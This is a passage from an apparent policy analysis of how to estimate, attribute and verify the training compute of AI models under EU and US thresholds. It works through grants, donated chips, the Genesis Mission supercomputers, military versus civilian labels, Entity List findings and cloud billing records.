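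1.8 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

At that rate, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A $1 million grant spent entirely on training compute for one language model would buy about seven times the 10^23 FLOP in the EU's criterion for general-purpose models. If utilisation is between 20% and 60%, 10^25 FLOP costs between $9 million and $28 million, and any error in the assumed price widens that range.

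The conversion gives very inaccurate estimates when an institute doesn't pay the market price. The table shows what an analyst would estimate from the recorded value, at $2 per H100-hour, for a run of 10 million H100-hours. Such a run performs 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| Terms | Recorded value | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $20 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | None |
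| A quarter of the market price | $5 million | 3.6 × 10^24 | Four times too low |
| Free | $0 | 0 | The whole run is missing |
| Credits that the donor values at $4 an hour | $40 million | 2.8 × 10^25 | Twice too high |

The run exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold in every row, but an analyst who saw only the discounted invoice would estimate its compute at about a third of that threshold. Cash spent on training at or below the market price therefore gives a minimum estimate of compute, provided the assumed utilisation is right. A donor's valuation of its gift gives something closer to a maximum, because the donor has a reason to use its list price.

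Research grants also pay for much besides computing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards totaling $159 million, an average of about $13 million. A team that spent the average on H100s could perform 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. But the projects include a simulation of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and microchips for extreme environments. Much of the money will presumably pay for scientists and laboratory work, and some teams may receive machine time separately, so the converted figure is a poor estimate of the compute each team will use.

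### Free machine time and donated chips

An allocation on a public machine often has no price. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre gave the Apertus project over 10 million GPU-hours on chips of the same generation as the H100. At $2 an hour, that time would have cost more than $20 million, but the universities' accounts might show no such payment. The centre pays for the time through its spending on equipment, electricity and salaries, which also supports every other project on the machine. The GPU-hours in the allocation letter are therefore much better evidence of compute than any sum of money.

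Donated chips cause a different error, because the gift appears in the accounts once but the chips run for years. If a company gives a university 1,000 H100s that it values at $30,000 each, an analyst who converts the $30 million at $2 per GPU-hour gets 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. If the chips are busy 80% of the time for four years, they deliver 28 million GPU-hours, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation. A model trained in the third year would have used many of those hours without any new entry in the accounts. If the company lends the chips instead, the university may not record a gift at all.

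The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, has this kind of mixed support. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for an Ai2 project to build open models for science ($75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia). Converting the whole sum at $2 an hour gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the threshold in the American state laws. This would be a poor estimate of the training compute for any one Ai2 model, because the support covers several models and other work, and Nvidia's share comes largely as equipment and software whose dollar value depends on Nvidia's own prices.

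Attributing Ai2's training compute is easier than estimating it. Ai2 is the developer because it decides what to train and publishes the results. The NSF and Nvidia are payers, and the host is whoever operates the servers. Providing hardware doesn't make Nvidia responsible for Ai2's count, though a chip donor would have a larger role if it also chose the training data or took exclusive rights to the weights.

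### Pledges of compute credits

Credits are the hardest form of support to convert into compute, because a funder can announce them long before anyone uses them. The main American example is the Genesis Mission, a programme that the Department of Energy has led since November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion to the programme's consortium in October 2026. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other companies, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million.

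If the whole $2.4 billion went to renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would buy 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 17 runs at the American threshold. The actual training total will be far lower, because the pledge combines AI tools and computing in a single sum. A company such as OpenAI could meet much of its share by giving scientists access to finished models. Running those models is inference, which a training count normally excludes, although it could count towards the EU total if a team used the output as private training data.

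Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft had earlier pledged $60 million, of which $40 million was cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million was for engineering, deployment and similar support. Converting all $60 million into FLOP would overestimate the computing by half, even if researchers spent every credit on training. At the assumed price, the credits would buy about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be enough for one team to pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but 100 teams with equal shares would have 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP each.

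Donated computing credits can add to a model's training compute only if someone redeems them, so an analyst needs to know who redeemed them, for which service and in which months. The donor's billing system should contain this information. If the donor is a cloud company, it is also the host. The research team is the developer if it directs the training and keeps the weights.

### Several funders for one model

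A large project may combine money and machine time from several agencies, each of which reports only its own contribution. Suppose three agencies each pay for 3 million H100-hours on the same model. Each contribution comes to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the model's total is 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it. The Genesis Mission makes such combinations more likely because, according to Wilkinson, it now includes more than a dozen federal agencies.

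Adding the agencies' reports together can also overstate the compute. If each agency lists the finished model among its achievements and gives the compute for the whole run, the sum will be three times the true figure. Pledges can be double-counted in the same way. In November 2026, MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* quoted Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the programme, as valuing partners' computing and technology contributions at $2.5 billion. This is probably the October pledge plus a few smaller ones, so adding the two figures would count most of the money twice.

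Gil linked the $2.5 billion to a portfolio of 297 projects. An equal split would give each project $8.4 million, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP at $2 an hour. Nothing suggests the companies will divide their support equally, and many of the projects may never train a large model.

### Machines shared with companies

A public laboratory's name in a scheduler log doesn't mean that a public project used the machine. The clearest documented example is Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that opened to scientific users in November 2026. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) operates it for the Department of Energy, which invested in it with the chipmaker AMD. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters report that the $1 billion project for Lux and a second machine, Discovery, would combine public and private money and that the government would share the computing capacity with the companies.

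OLCF reports that half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission and half to paid use by public and private partners. AMD uses some of the paid half for its own development and testing and offers some to new customers. Attributing all the node-hours to the Energy Department's research would roughly double the true figure.

The paid half could support large commercial runs. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months, which is 1.4 million GPU-hours at eight GPUs per node. OLCF gives a peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU for 8-bit training. At 20% utilisation, close to what the Apertus team achieved in its 8-bit trial, the minimum purchase would deliver 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that bought twice the minimum could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold on a national laboratory's machine.

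For such a run, OLCF is the host and the customer is the payer. The customer is also the developer if it directs the training and controls the weights. AMD's engineers may help with performance, but this technical support doesn't make AMD the developer. AMD is the developer when it trains its own model in its reserved time. The scheduler log can be used to distinguish these cases only if OLCF gives each customer and each AMD project its own account.

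Much less is known about how the Genesis half is divided. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* names three projects with time on the machine, covering fusion plant design, custom models for materials and manufacturing, and water forecasts. Without hours for each project, an outsider can only say that each gets between zero and 1.75 million node-hours a year. The materials project is the most likely of the three to train large models, but its description isn't enough to estimate its FLOP.

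### Who owns and may use Solstice and Equinox

The terms for two larger machines planned for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, are far less settled. The laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced them in October 2025 as a joint project of the laboratory, the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox is to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. A training run on 100,000 GPUs could pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month even at the speed of the older H100, so whose run it is could have legal consequences in the United States too.

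The announcement calls Solstice the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories but doesn't name an owner for either machine. It describes an arrangement in which government and industry share the investment and the computing power, but doesn't give each side's share. Scientists at Argonne and across the country are to have access, and the planned uses include training frontier models for open science. It is unclear which companies may also use the machines and whether they may keep the resulting models.

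It isn't certain who will operate them either. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* places both on the laboratory's campus, with Equinox in its existing computing building. That makes Argonne the likely host, but a company could run equipment on the laboratory's land. Oracle's chief executive said the collaboration would draw on Oracle's cloud service, so Oracle might manage some of the access.

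The start dates are uncertain too. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, while ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, an undated page from Argonne's computing facility, describes both machines as still in early development. An analyst shouldn't credit either machine with training compute for months when it wasn't running.

Argonne's later plans suggest that private investors may pay for much of its largest machine. In July 2026, the laboratory asked companies and universities how to build and finance a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the laboratory wanted at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months. It also invited organisations to use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve capacity. According to Smith's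 *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026), the centre would have about 100,000 GPUs, which Nvidia had agreed to supply.

The centre is probably Solstice under a new plan, or a replacement for it, because the site, supplier and number of GPUs match. Neither news report makes that connection, so an analyst should record it as an inference. The request also did not settle governance or access, so an analyst cannot yet tell from the $6 billion figure who will own the chips or which users will have priority.

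Universities are worried about the price. In its August 2026 response to the request, the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents 112 research computing organisations, asked Argonne to keep an affordable tier for academic researchers and students, including those at smaller institutions (CASC, 2026). It also wanted regional computing hubs to be able to reserve capacity for groups of institutions that couldn't each negotiate a contract.

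Both proposals would help smaller universities but make compute harder to count. Under an academic tier, two teams could pay very different amounts for the same number of operations, as in the price table above. If a regional hub held the reservation, Argonne's records might list the hub instead of the university that trained the model. Argonne could avoid this by requiring every job to list the developer as well as the account holder.

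The entries for owner and payer should stay blank for both machines until the partners publish their contracts. The entry for developer has to stay blank as well, because a single machine can have hundreds of developers, who have to be identified separately for each run.

### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1, a planned AI model for scientific computing, reverses the usual arrangement, in which a private or academic team trains on a government machine. The Energy Department runs the programme. Arcee AI (2026), the American company that will train the model, announced that it would also secure the compute, curate the training data and handle the release. Scientists at the national laboratories are to supply reviewed material, define the tasks, design evaluations and check the results.

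Argonne hosts the website where outside organisations offer data and expertise. The announcement doesn't say where Arcee will train the model, so the web address doesn't establish that Argonne will also host the training. Arcee may rent a commercial cloud, use its own machines or accept capacity from others, since the programme invites infrastructure providers to offer more. The training could therefore have several hosts, none of them a national laboratory.

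The payer is also unknown. Securing the compute could mean that Arcee pays for it, that the department reimburses Arcee or that a cloud company donates the time. The announcement gives no sum, model size or training compute. It commits Arcee to publishing the weights and a technical report, which could reveal the model's size and the amount of training data but might not show who paid.

Arcee is still the best candidate for developer. It directs the training and presumably controls the weights first, since it will produce and release them. If Arcee uploads the model under its own name and people in the EU can download it, Arcee would normally be the provider there. The department could become the provider if it published the model under its own name, because Arcee would then have developed the model on the department's behalf.

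A release under both names would be harder to classify. The department arguably coordinates a collaboration, which would make it the provider under the Commission's usual rule. But Arcee leads the development and decides how to train, while the department's scientists contribute material and advice. The Commission would probably need to see the contract between Arcee and the department to decide. Under the American state laws, Arcee would be the developer if the run passed 10^26 FLOP, because it would have trained the model, and having a government partner would not remove its duties.

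Some of the compute in the EU total could also come from contributors. The programme asks them for expert demonstrations, task environments and other training material. If a university generated some of that material with an AI model and kept it private, Arcee would have to ask how much compute the university used to generate it when accepting the data.

### The entry that public records need

Public grant databases typically list a project's title, lead institution, dates and funding. Computing centres that publish their allocations tend to list the lead researcher, the machine and the hours awarded, which is more useful for an estimate. Neither kind of list normally shows how many hours the team used, which model it trained or who holds the weights. The short descriptions of the Department of Energy's October awards name each lead body but don't give machine time.

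Recording only the lead body can leave out other participants. Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 Genesis awards, and the department required large teams to include a private partner under one $293 million funding call. According to MeriTalk, teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets rights to use them. The award's terms determine whether a model's weights count as an invention, so it may be impossible to judge a commercial partner's rights from the public entry.

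The most useful addition would be the number of chip-hours used to train each named model, broken down by type of chip. This would work whether the time was free, discounted or donated, and the model's name would let an analyst connect records from several funders. If three reports listed 4, 3 and 3 million H100-hours for the same model, the analyst could add them to get 10 million hours, or between 7 × 10^24 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% to 60% utilisation. That range is imprecise, but it is enough to justify asking for a better estimate.

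The main extra work for computing centres would be separating each model's training from the project's other jobs. Companies that pay for private use of a machine might object to publishing the figure, since it could reveal their plans to competitors. A centre could give these companies' entries to a regulator in confidence and publish only those for publicly funded work. The field wouldn't identify the developer unless it also named the organisation that controls the weights, but the hours are harder for an outsider to recover later than that name.

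## Testing whether a civilian label matches the use

An analyst can know who trained a model, whose machine they used and who paid, and still not know whether the work was civilian, because "civilian" can describe the budget, the institution, the model's purpose or its users. These can differ within one project. If a defence ministry pays a public university to train a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and both hospitals and army field clinics use it, the budget is military, the institution and purpose are civilian, and the users are a mix of the two.

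| Meaning | Test | Document that would answer it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | Which account paid for the machine time? | Contract or award record | One account can pay for many kinds of work |
| Institution | Who owns and directs the organisation? | Charter, management contract | A weapons laboratory can train a cancer model |
| Purpose | What did the developer build the model to do? | Approved project proposal, training plan | Many scientific models have civil and military uses |
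| User | Who receives the weights or uses the output? | Licence, delivery record, access log | Users can change after training |

A project proposal is often the easiest document to obtain, but the developer writes it, usually to win machine time. A delivery record is better evidence because the recipient should hold a matching copy. The analyst should record all four answers with dates instead of choosing one label, because different rules depend on different answers. For example, the EU's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, while New York's university exemption depends on the institution and what it is doing.

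### Open and classified work in one American system

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Some, such as Argonne, mainly do open science. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains and develops the country's nuclear weapons. The Genesis Mission covers both groups. *The Genesis Mission* (US Department of Energy, 2025) describes a single programme for energy, discovery science and national security. The department has organised shared teams that use data and research facilities from both the department and the NNSA.

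A Genesis label doesn't show whether a run is civilian. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of the programme's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. One would help investigators trace radioactive material after an attack, and another would speed up the handover from warhead designers to manufacturers. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, told the magazine that much of the other science also has security uses. A particle accelerator, for example, can help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

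Classified work includes building AI models as well as using them. In December 2025, the NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas on how to develop AI in classified settings, prepare training data and improve models. Its aims included faster nuclear weapons development and better nonproliferation work.

The government publishes more about computing on the open side, such as the GPU numbers for Solstice and Equinox and the node-hours on Lux. For two new machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named the manufacturer and the chip family but not the number of chips, so an outsider can't yet calculate even a maximum for their compute. The machines are due in 2027 and 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026).

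Los Alamos expects two machines, Mission and Vision, to have similar AI capabilities. Mission will run only classified work. Vision will be open to unclassified work, and its planned projects include national security as well as materials, energy and biomedical research. An analyst who treated "unclassified" as "civilian" would misclassify some of these projects, because the term describes only who may see the work. Separate project accounts will matter here too, because several user groups will be able to share Vision at once.

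A machine's status can also change. Los Alamos National Laboratory opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024 and used it for about a year of open science before moving it to a classified network. The laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) quotes an official saying that this had always been the plan. A paper that credits Venado for its computing could therefore describe open or classified work, depending on when the job ran.

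By August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) was running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado for researchers at the NNSA laboratories. That is inference, so it adds nothing to o3's training compute. Counting all of Venado's hours on the classified network as military training would overestimate military training compute by an unknown amount.

The same caution applies to the NNSA's first public result from Genesis, a test vehicle called Aires Tide that its scientists dropped from 32,000 feet in May 2026. The NNSA (2026) credits Venado and Livermore's El Capitan with helping design it. The designers could have used those machines to run conventional simulations, run a finished AI model or train a new one, and only training would count. El Capitan's published speed doesn't help distinguish these uses.

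Some military work appears in budget records but not in a programme's name. In January 2026, FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* used federal spending records to identify a $10 million contract with Amazon's cloud company for an "AWS Genesis Demonstrator". The NNSA's Weapons Activities Office funds the work, which runs in a classified cloud. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $10 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or a fourteenth of the American state threshold. The actual training compute is probably much lower, because the contract is for testing AI concepts and a classified cloud likely costs more than an ordinary one.

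A whole laboratory's budget is much less informative. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns on nuclear weapons near Livermore, reports that about 89% of the laboratory's 2027 budget request is for weapons activities. The group infers that most of Livermore's AI work relates to weapons too. The inference is a reasonable first guess, but the budget share is a poor way to divide up FLOP, because the same budget pays for high explosives research, lasers and other work that uses no AI training.

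Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL selected to lead 10 projects under DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes projects in biology, Earth systems, fusion and other sciences. Applying the 89% to these projects would label nearly all of them military, while going by their titles would label them all civilian. Tri-Valley CAREs argues that even basic science at Livermore can strengthen the staff, models and machines that the weapons programme uses. This is probably right, but a protein model isn't a weapons model just because the weapons programme also benefits from the work. The project plan and the list of people with access to the weights would be better evidence of how a model is used.

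### Chinese centres on the US Entity List

Much of the published evidence of military work by Chinese institutes comes from the US government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods and technology under American export rules. The bureau has listed seven of China's national supercomputing centres and one well-known AI institute. It gave its reasons in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) and *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), all published in the Federal Register.

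| Date | Research bodies | Stated ground | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT used American parts in two supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| April 2021 | Supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Obtaining American items for activities that support military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |
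| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Obtaining or trying to obtain American items for military modernisation; developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence | Presumption of denial |

The 2015 ground is the most specific about machines, naming TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 and the type of activity. It is a finding about purpose, and the committee behind it didn't claim that the three centres belonged to the military. One of them had its address at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. A related notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), gives clearer evidence about institutions and users. It reports that a research institute of the Chinese army owned the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, and that the server maker Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users.

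The 2021 ground is much vaguer. It covers four centres and three chip organisations together, and the "and/or" means a reader can't tell which centre supported which activity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities* (2021), the press release for the same decision, links the seven to building supercomputers for the military, but it also treats them as a group. One listed address for the Zhengzhou centre is a room in a university's drug research institute. This illustrates how hard it can be to separate civilian and military bodies by location, though it doesn't show that the centre did medical work.

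BAAI rejected its listing. It called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and said the decision was "without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It said that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international discussions on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). China's Foreign Ministry also objected.

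The American finding and BAAI's reply partly concern different meanings of "civilian". The bureau accused BAAI of building models for defence, while the institute described its legal form and its publications. Legal form is a poor guide to use, because a private non-profit can accept a defence contract, and a private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA. Open publication doesn't rule out a military purpose either, but it makes military use weak evidence against the developer, because any army can download an open model. The bureau's notice doesn't name a model, contract or defence customer. BAAI could answer the accusation more directly by publishing the contracts and funding for its largest models.

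The same tests would classify Los Alamos and Livermore as military institutions. American supercomputers also support nuclear weapons work, as the NNSA publicly states. The evidence differs between the countries mainly because the American laboratories' military role is reported by their own government, while the claims about the Chinese centres come from a rival government. An analyst should record who made each claim and apply the same four tests to both countries. An institution's military role would not decide whether a particular model was military in either country.

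### What a listing establishes

An Entity List entry establishes that an American committee, not a court, made a finding under export law. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide by majority vote. They need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation has acted, or poses a significant risk of acting, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee doesn't have to publish the facts it relied on. The bureau explained in its 2015 notice that the committee can use classified information when it reviews removal requests.

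None of the grounds for listing the research bodies includes a figure for training compute. The 2015 finding concerns nuclear explosive activities and doesn't mention AI training. A listed centre may have trained a very large model, hundreds of small ones or none. Even if a finding that a centre served the military is true, it doesn't show what share of the centre's node-hours went to military work. If a university used 2 million GPU-hours at a listed centre to train a weather model, another customer's weapons simulations there wouldn't make those hours military.

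The licence policy doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. The committee chose case-by-case review for the centres it linked to nuclear explosive activities, and a stricter presumption of denial for BAAI ten years later. The length of a listing is also weak evidence of current work. Removing an organisation takes a unanimous vote, so a centre could stay on the list for years after it stopped serving military users.

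Listings are more useful for finding the other names an institute uses. According to the 2019 notice, NUDT had continued to obtain goods using a different name and four new addresses, and the 2025 notice lists "Zhiyuan" as another name for BAAI. An analyst who searches scheduler logs or published papers for only one name could miss part of an institute's work.

### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

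The EU AI Act applies a test based on use. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. The exclusion therefore covers a targeting system that a university builds only for its country's army, but not a general chatbot that a defence ministry offers to the public.

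According to DATUREX's *Recital 24*, the EU AI Act excludes military uses because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Under the recital, the Act applies if somebody uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, and that user has to make the system comply. If an army uses a civilian system, that military use is outside the Act. A system placed on the market for both civilian and military purposes is covered.

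The EU amended Article 2 in 2026, according to a later annotated copy, *Article 2*. Modulos, which sells compliance software, still describes the exclusion in the same terms after that reform, but a developer who wants to rely on the exclusion should check the current official text.

The exclusion's boundaries have been disputed since the Act was a proposal. ECNL (2022), a European civil society organisation, objected that neither the draft nor the treaty provisions it cited defined "military purposes". The final exclusion added national security, which may be harder to separate from other work. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security. For example, a language model that helps both an intelligence service and the police would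 be difficult to classify.

The exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, while the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds apply to general-purpose models, which is a more immediate problem for anyone counting compute. A system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained network inside it. Read literally, the exclusion might not cover a bare model that a laboratory supplies only to a defence ministry. A court could still decide that regulating such a model would interfere with national security, which the same article protects separately. A developer that supplies one model to both defence and civilian customers has a much weaker argument for exclusion and should expect the normal duties to apply.

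### When the use changes after training

A change in how a model is used can create or remove the duty to report its training compute, even though the amount of compute stays the same. Suppose a European institute trains a language model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

| What the institute does | Compute behind the weights (FLOP) | Notification to the Commission? |
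|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model for research, then gives it to a defence ministry for military use only | 1.5 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| Releases the model to the public, and a ministry later adopts it | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes, because of the public release |
| Trains the model for a ministry, then releases it to the public | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes, once it plans the release |
| Offers the model to ministries and companies from the start | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

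The Act excludes the research model while it serves only research, and the military exclusion probably applies once the ministry takes it over. The institute could therefore train the model well above the threshold and pass it on without ever sending a notice.

If the ministry also trains the model further, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it would normally become the provider of a modified model, because that is more than a third of the original compute. It does not have to send a notice while the use stays exclusively military. If it later releases this version for civilian use, the total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That total includes the classified training compute because it contributed to the model's capabilities, and no rule excludes compute for being classified.

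The calculation is less clear if the institute itself does the military training. Suppose it has released a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 1.5 × 10^24 to make a secret version for a ministry, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The Commission treats the original developer's later training as part of the same model, so the institute might have to notify. But the secret training never changed the public weights, so tracing those weights back through their checkpoints would leave it out. Leaving it out fits the purpose of the threshold better, provided the institute doesn't later merge the secret version into the public one.

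Moving a model from military to civilian use causes greater practical problems, because the compute records may stay classified. Suppose a university receives a 70-billion-parameter model from a defence laboratory. It can count the parameters in the weights but can't see how many tokens the laboratory used for training. Training on 2 trillion tokens would have taken 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and training on 25 trillion would have taken 1.05 × 10^25, so the university couldn't tell whether the model was above the systemic-risk threshold.

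Without an estimate, it would also face the Commission's much lower substitute limit on further training. The defence laboratory could prevent this by declassifying the total FLOP when it hands over the weights. It wouldn't need to reveal the training data.

In Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that military systems trained on classified or biased data might not meet EU standards if reused in civilian life. Such a model might not satisfy the Act's requirement for a public summary of its training data, even if its FLOP total is correct.

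### One count or separate regimes

A regulator could count every large training run the same way, whatever its purpose. The arithmetic is identical, and so is much of the risk, although an army's model may be more attractive to steal. Counting every run also removes the incentive to relabel one. If military work is exempt, a developer close to a threshold could seek a small defence contract to qualify, or a government could move a national project onto a classified network. If a model's use changed later, there would still be a total recorded while the logs existed.

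The argument for separate regimes is mainly about verification. States are very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read scheduler logs at a weapons laboratory, because job names, sizes and dates could reveal what its scientists are working on. Even a single total might reveal how large a military model is. If a treaty or law required full access, it could lose the support of the states with the largest machines, and inspectors would then have no chance of checking those states' civilian sites. The EU also has a legal reason for a separate regime, because its member states kept control of national security.

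Separate regimes need a rule for what falls under each, though, and the American laboratories show how hard it would be to write one. Vision will run both national security and biomedical projects, and Venado switched categories after a year. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026), the NNSA plans to combine shared AI infrastructure with research for its own missions under Genesis. A rule based on institutions would exempt Livermore's biology projects, while one based on machines would have to reclassify a machine whenever a laboratory changed its network connection.

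The case for treating military and civilian laboratories alike is convincing for counting compute, because a military laboratory can use the same formulas without showing its total to anyone abroad, but the case for separate treatment is convincing for inspection. A workable arrangement would have every laboratory calculate training compute the same way, let officials with security clearance check classified runs, and require the total to accompany any weights transferred to civilian use. Mixed projects would follow the civilian rules, as they already do under the EU exclusion.

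National officials could still understate a military total, and other countries would have few direct ways to correct it. The arrangement would be more useful within a country, where a regulator needs to know what a civilian institute has received from a defence institute. Hosts could help by publishing when a machine moves between open and classified networks, as Los Alamos did in general terms for Venado, and how many node-hours it spends on each. Those figures would reveal little about any single project but would stop an analyst from counting a year of classified work as open science.

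## Checking claims against cloud and chip records

Suppose an institute reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. It may have counted correctly, misread a log or left out a stage, and a regulator who has only the institute's files can't tell which. The regulator can use the host's own records to work out the most computing the institute could have done on the host's machine. Records from the companies that sold and shipped the chips can help the regulator find machines the institute didn't mention.

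### What a cloud host already records

A cloud company has to know which chips each customer reserved and for how long, because it bills for them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used commercial providers' privacy policies and interviews with the providers to work out what else these companies collect.

| Record | Does the host have it? | What it can show | Can the customer distort it? |
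|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who holds the account | Often, with false details |
| Chips reserved and hours used | Yes, for billing | The capacity ceiling | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Which servers worked together, and roughly how hard | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some hosts | Utilisation and type of work | Yes, with a similar loss |
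| Code, training data, model settings | No | Almost everything a regulator wants | Not applicable |

Billing records alone give only an upper limit on training compute. If the institute reserved 10,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could have performed at most 5.1 × 10^25 operations at their 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The 8 × 10^24 FLOP in its report would mean an average utilisation of 16%. That is low but possible, because the chips may have sat idle or trained several models. The low figure doesn't show that the report is false, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask for the training plan.

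The ceiling has to use the fastest number format the chip supports. With 8-bit numbers, it would be about 10^26 FLOP, so an institute's report of 6 × 10^25 FLOP could be true.

Ceilings are more useful for clearing small users than for catching large ones. A university that rented 500 H100s for the same 60 days could have performed no more than 5.1 × 10^24 operations on them, even with 8-bit numbers. The regulator can rule out a run above 10^25 FLOP on those chips without seeing any code, data or job names.

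Hosts can narrow the range by reading counters inside the chips, which record how many operations each chip performed, so utilisation doesn't have to be guessed. Heim and colleagues treat this count as an upper limit, because some of the operations may have been unrelated to the training run. The count would also include the recomputation that the European Commission lets developers leave out. On "bare-metal" servers, where the customer controls all the software, the host has trouble reading the counters but still controls the network.

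### How many H100s it takes to reach 10^26

Heim and colleagues include an example that a regulator could easily adopt as a rule of thumb. They write that a customer needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. They don't give the peak speed behind this figure, but it follows from the other numbers:

10^26 / (60,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 0.34) = 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s

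This is 64% of the H100's usual 16-bit peak, and it doesn't match any of Nvidia's standard figures for the chip. The table shows how the number of chips changes with the assumed peak.

| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | H100s needed for 10^26 in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^14, implied by the example | 60,000 |
| 7.6 × 10^14, the slower plug-in card in 16-bit | 50,000 |
| 9.89 × 10^14, the standard version in 16-bit | 38,000 |
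| 1.98 × 10^15, the standard version in 8-bit | 19,000 |

The standard 16-bit figure of 38,000 is the best to use. Few runs would reach 34% of the 8-bit peak (the Apertus team's 8-bit trial reached about 21%), so 19,000 is probably too low. A host that examined only customers with 60,000 chips or more would miss a customer with 40,000, who could pass the American state threshold in 86 days.

### Telling training from other work

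A ceiling doesn't show how the chips were used. The same 10,000 chips could train one large model, train fifty small ones, run inference for users or simulate the climate. Large training runs are recognisable, though, because they keep thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, and the servers exchange large amounts of data with one another but little with the internet. Inference rises and falls with demand, and each request involves internet traffic.

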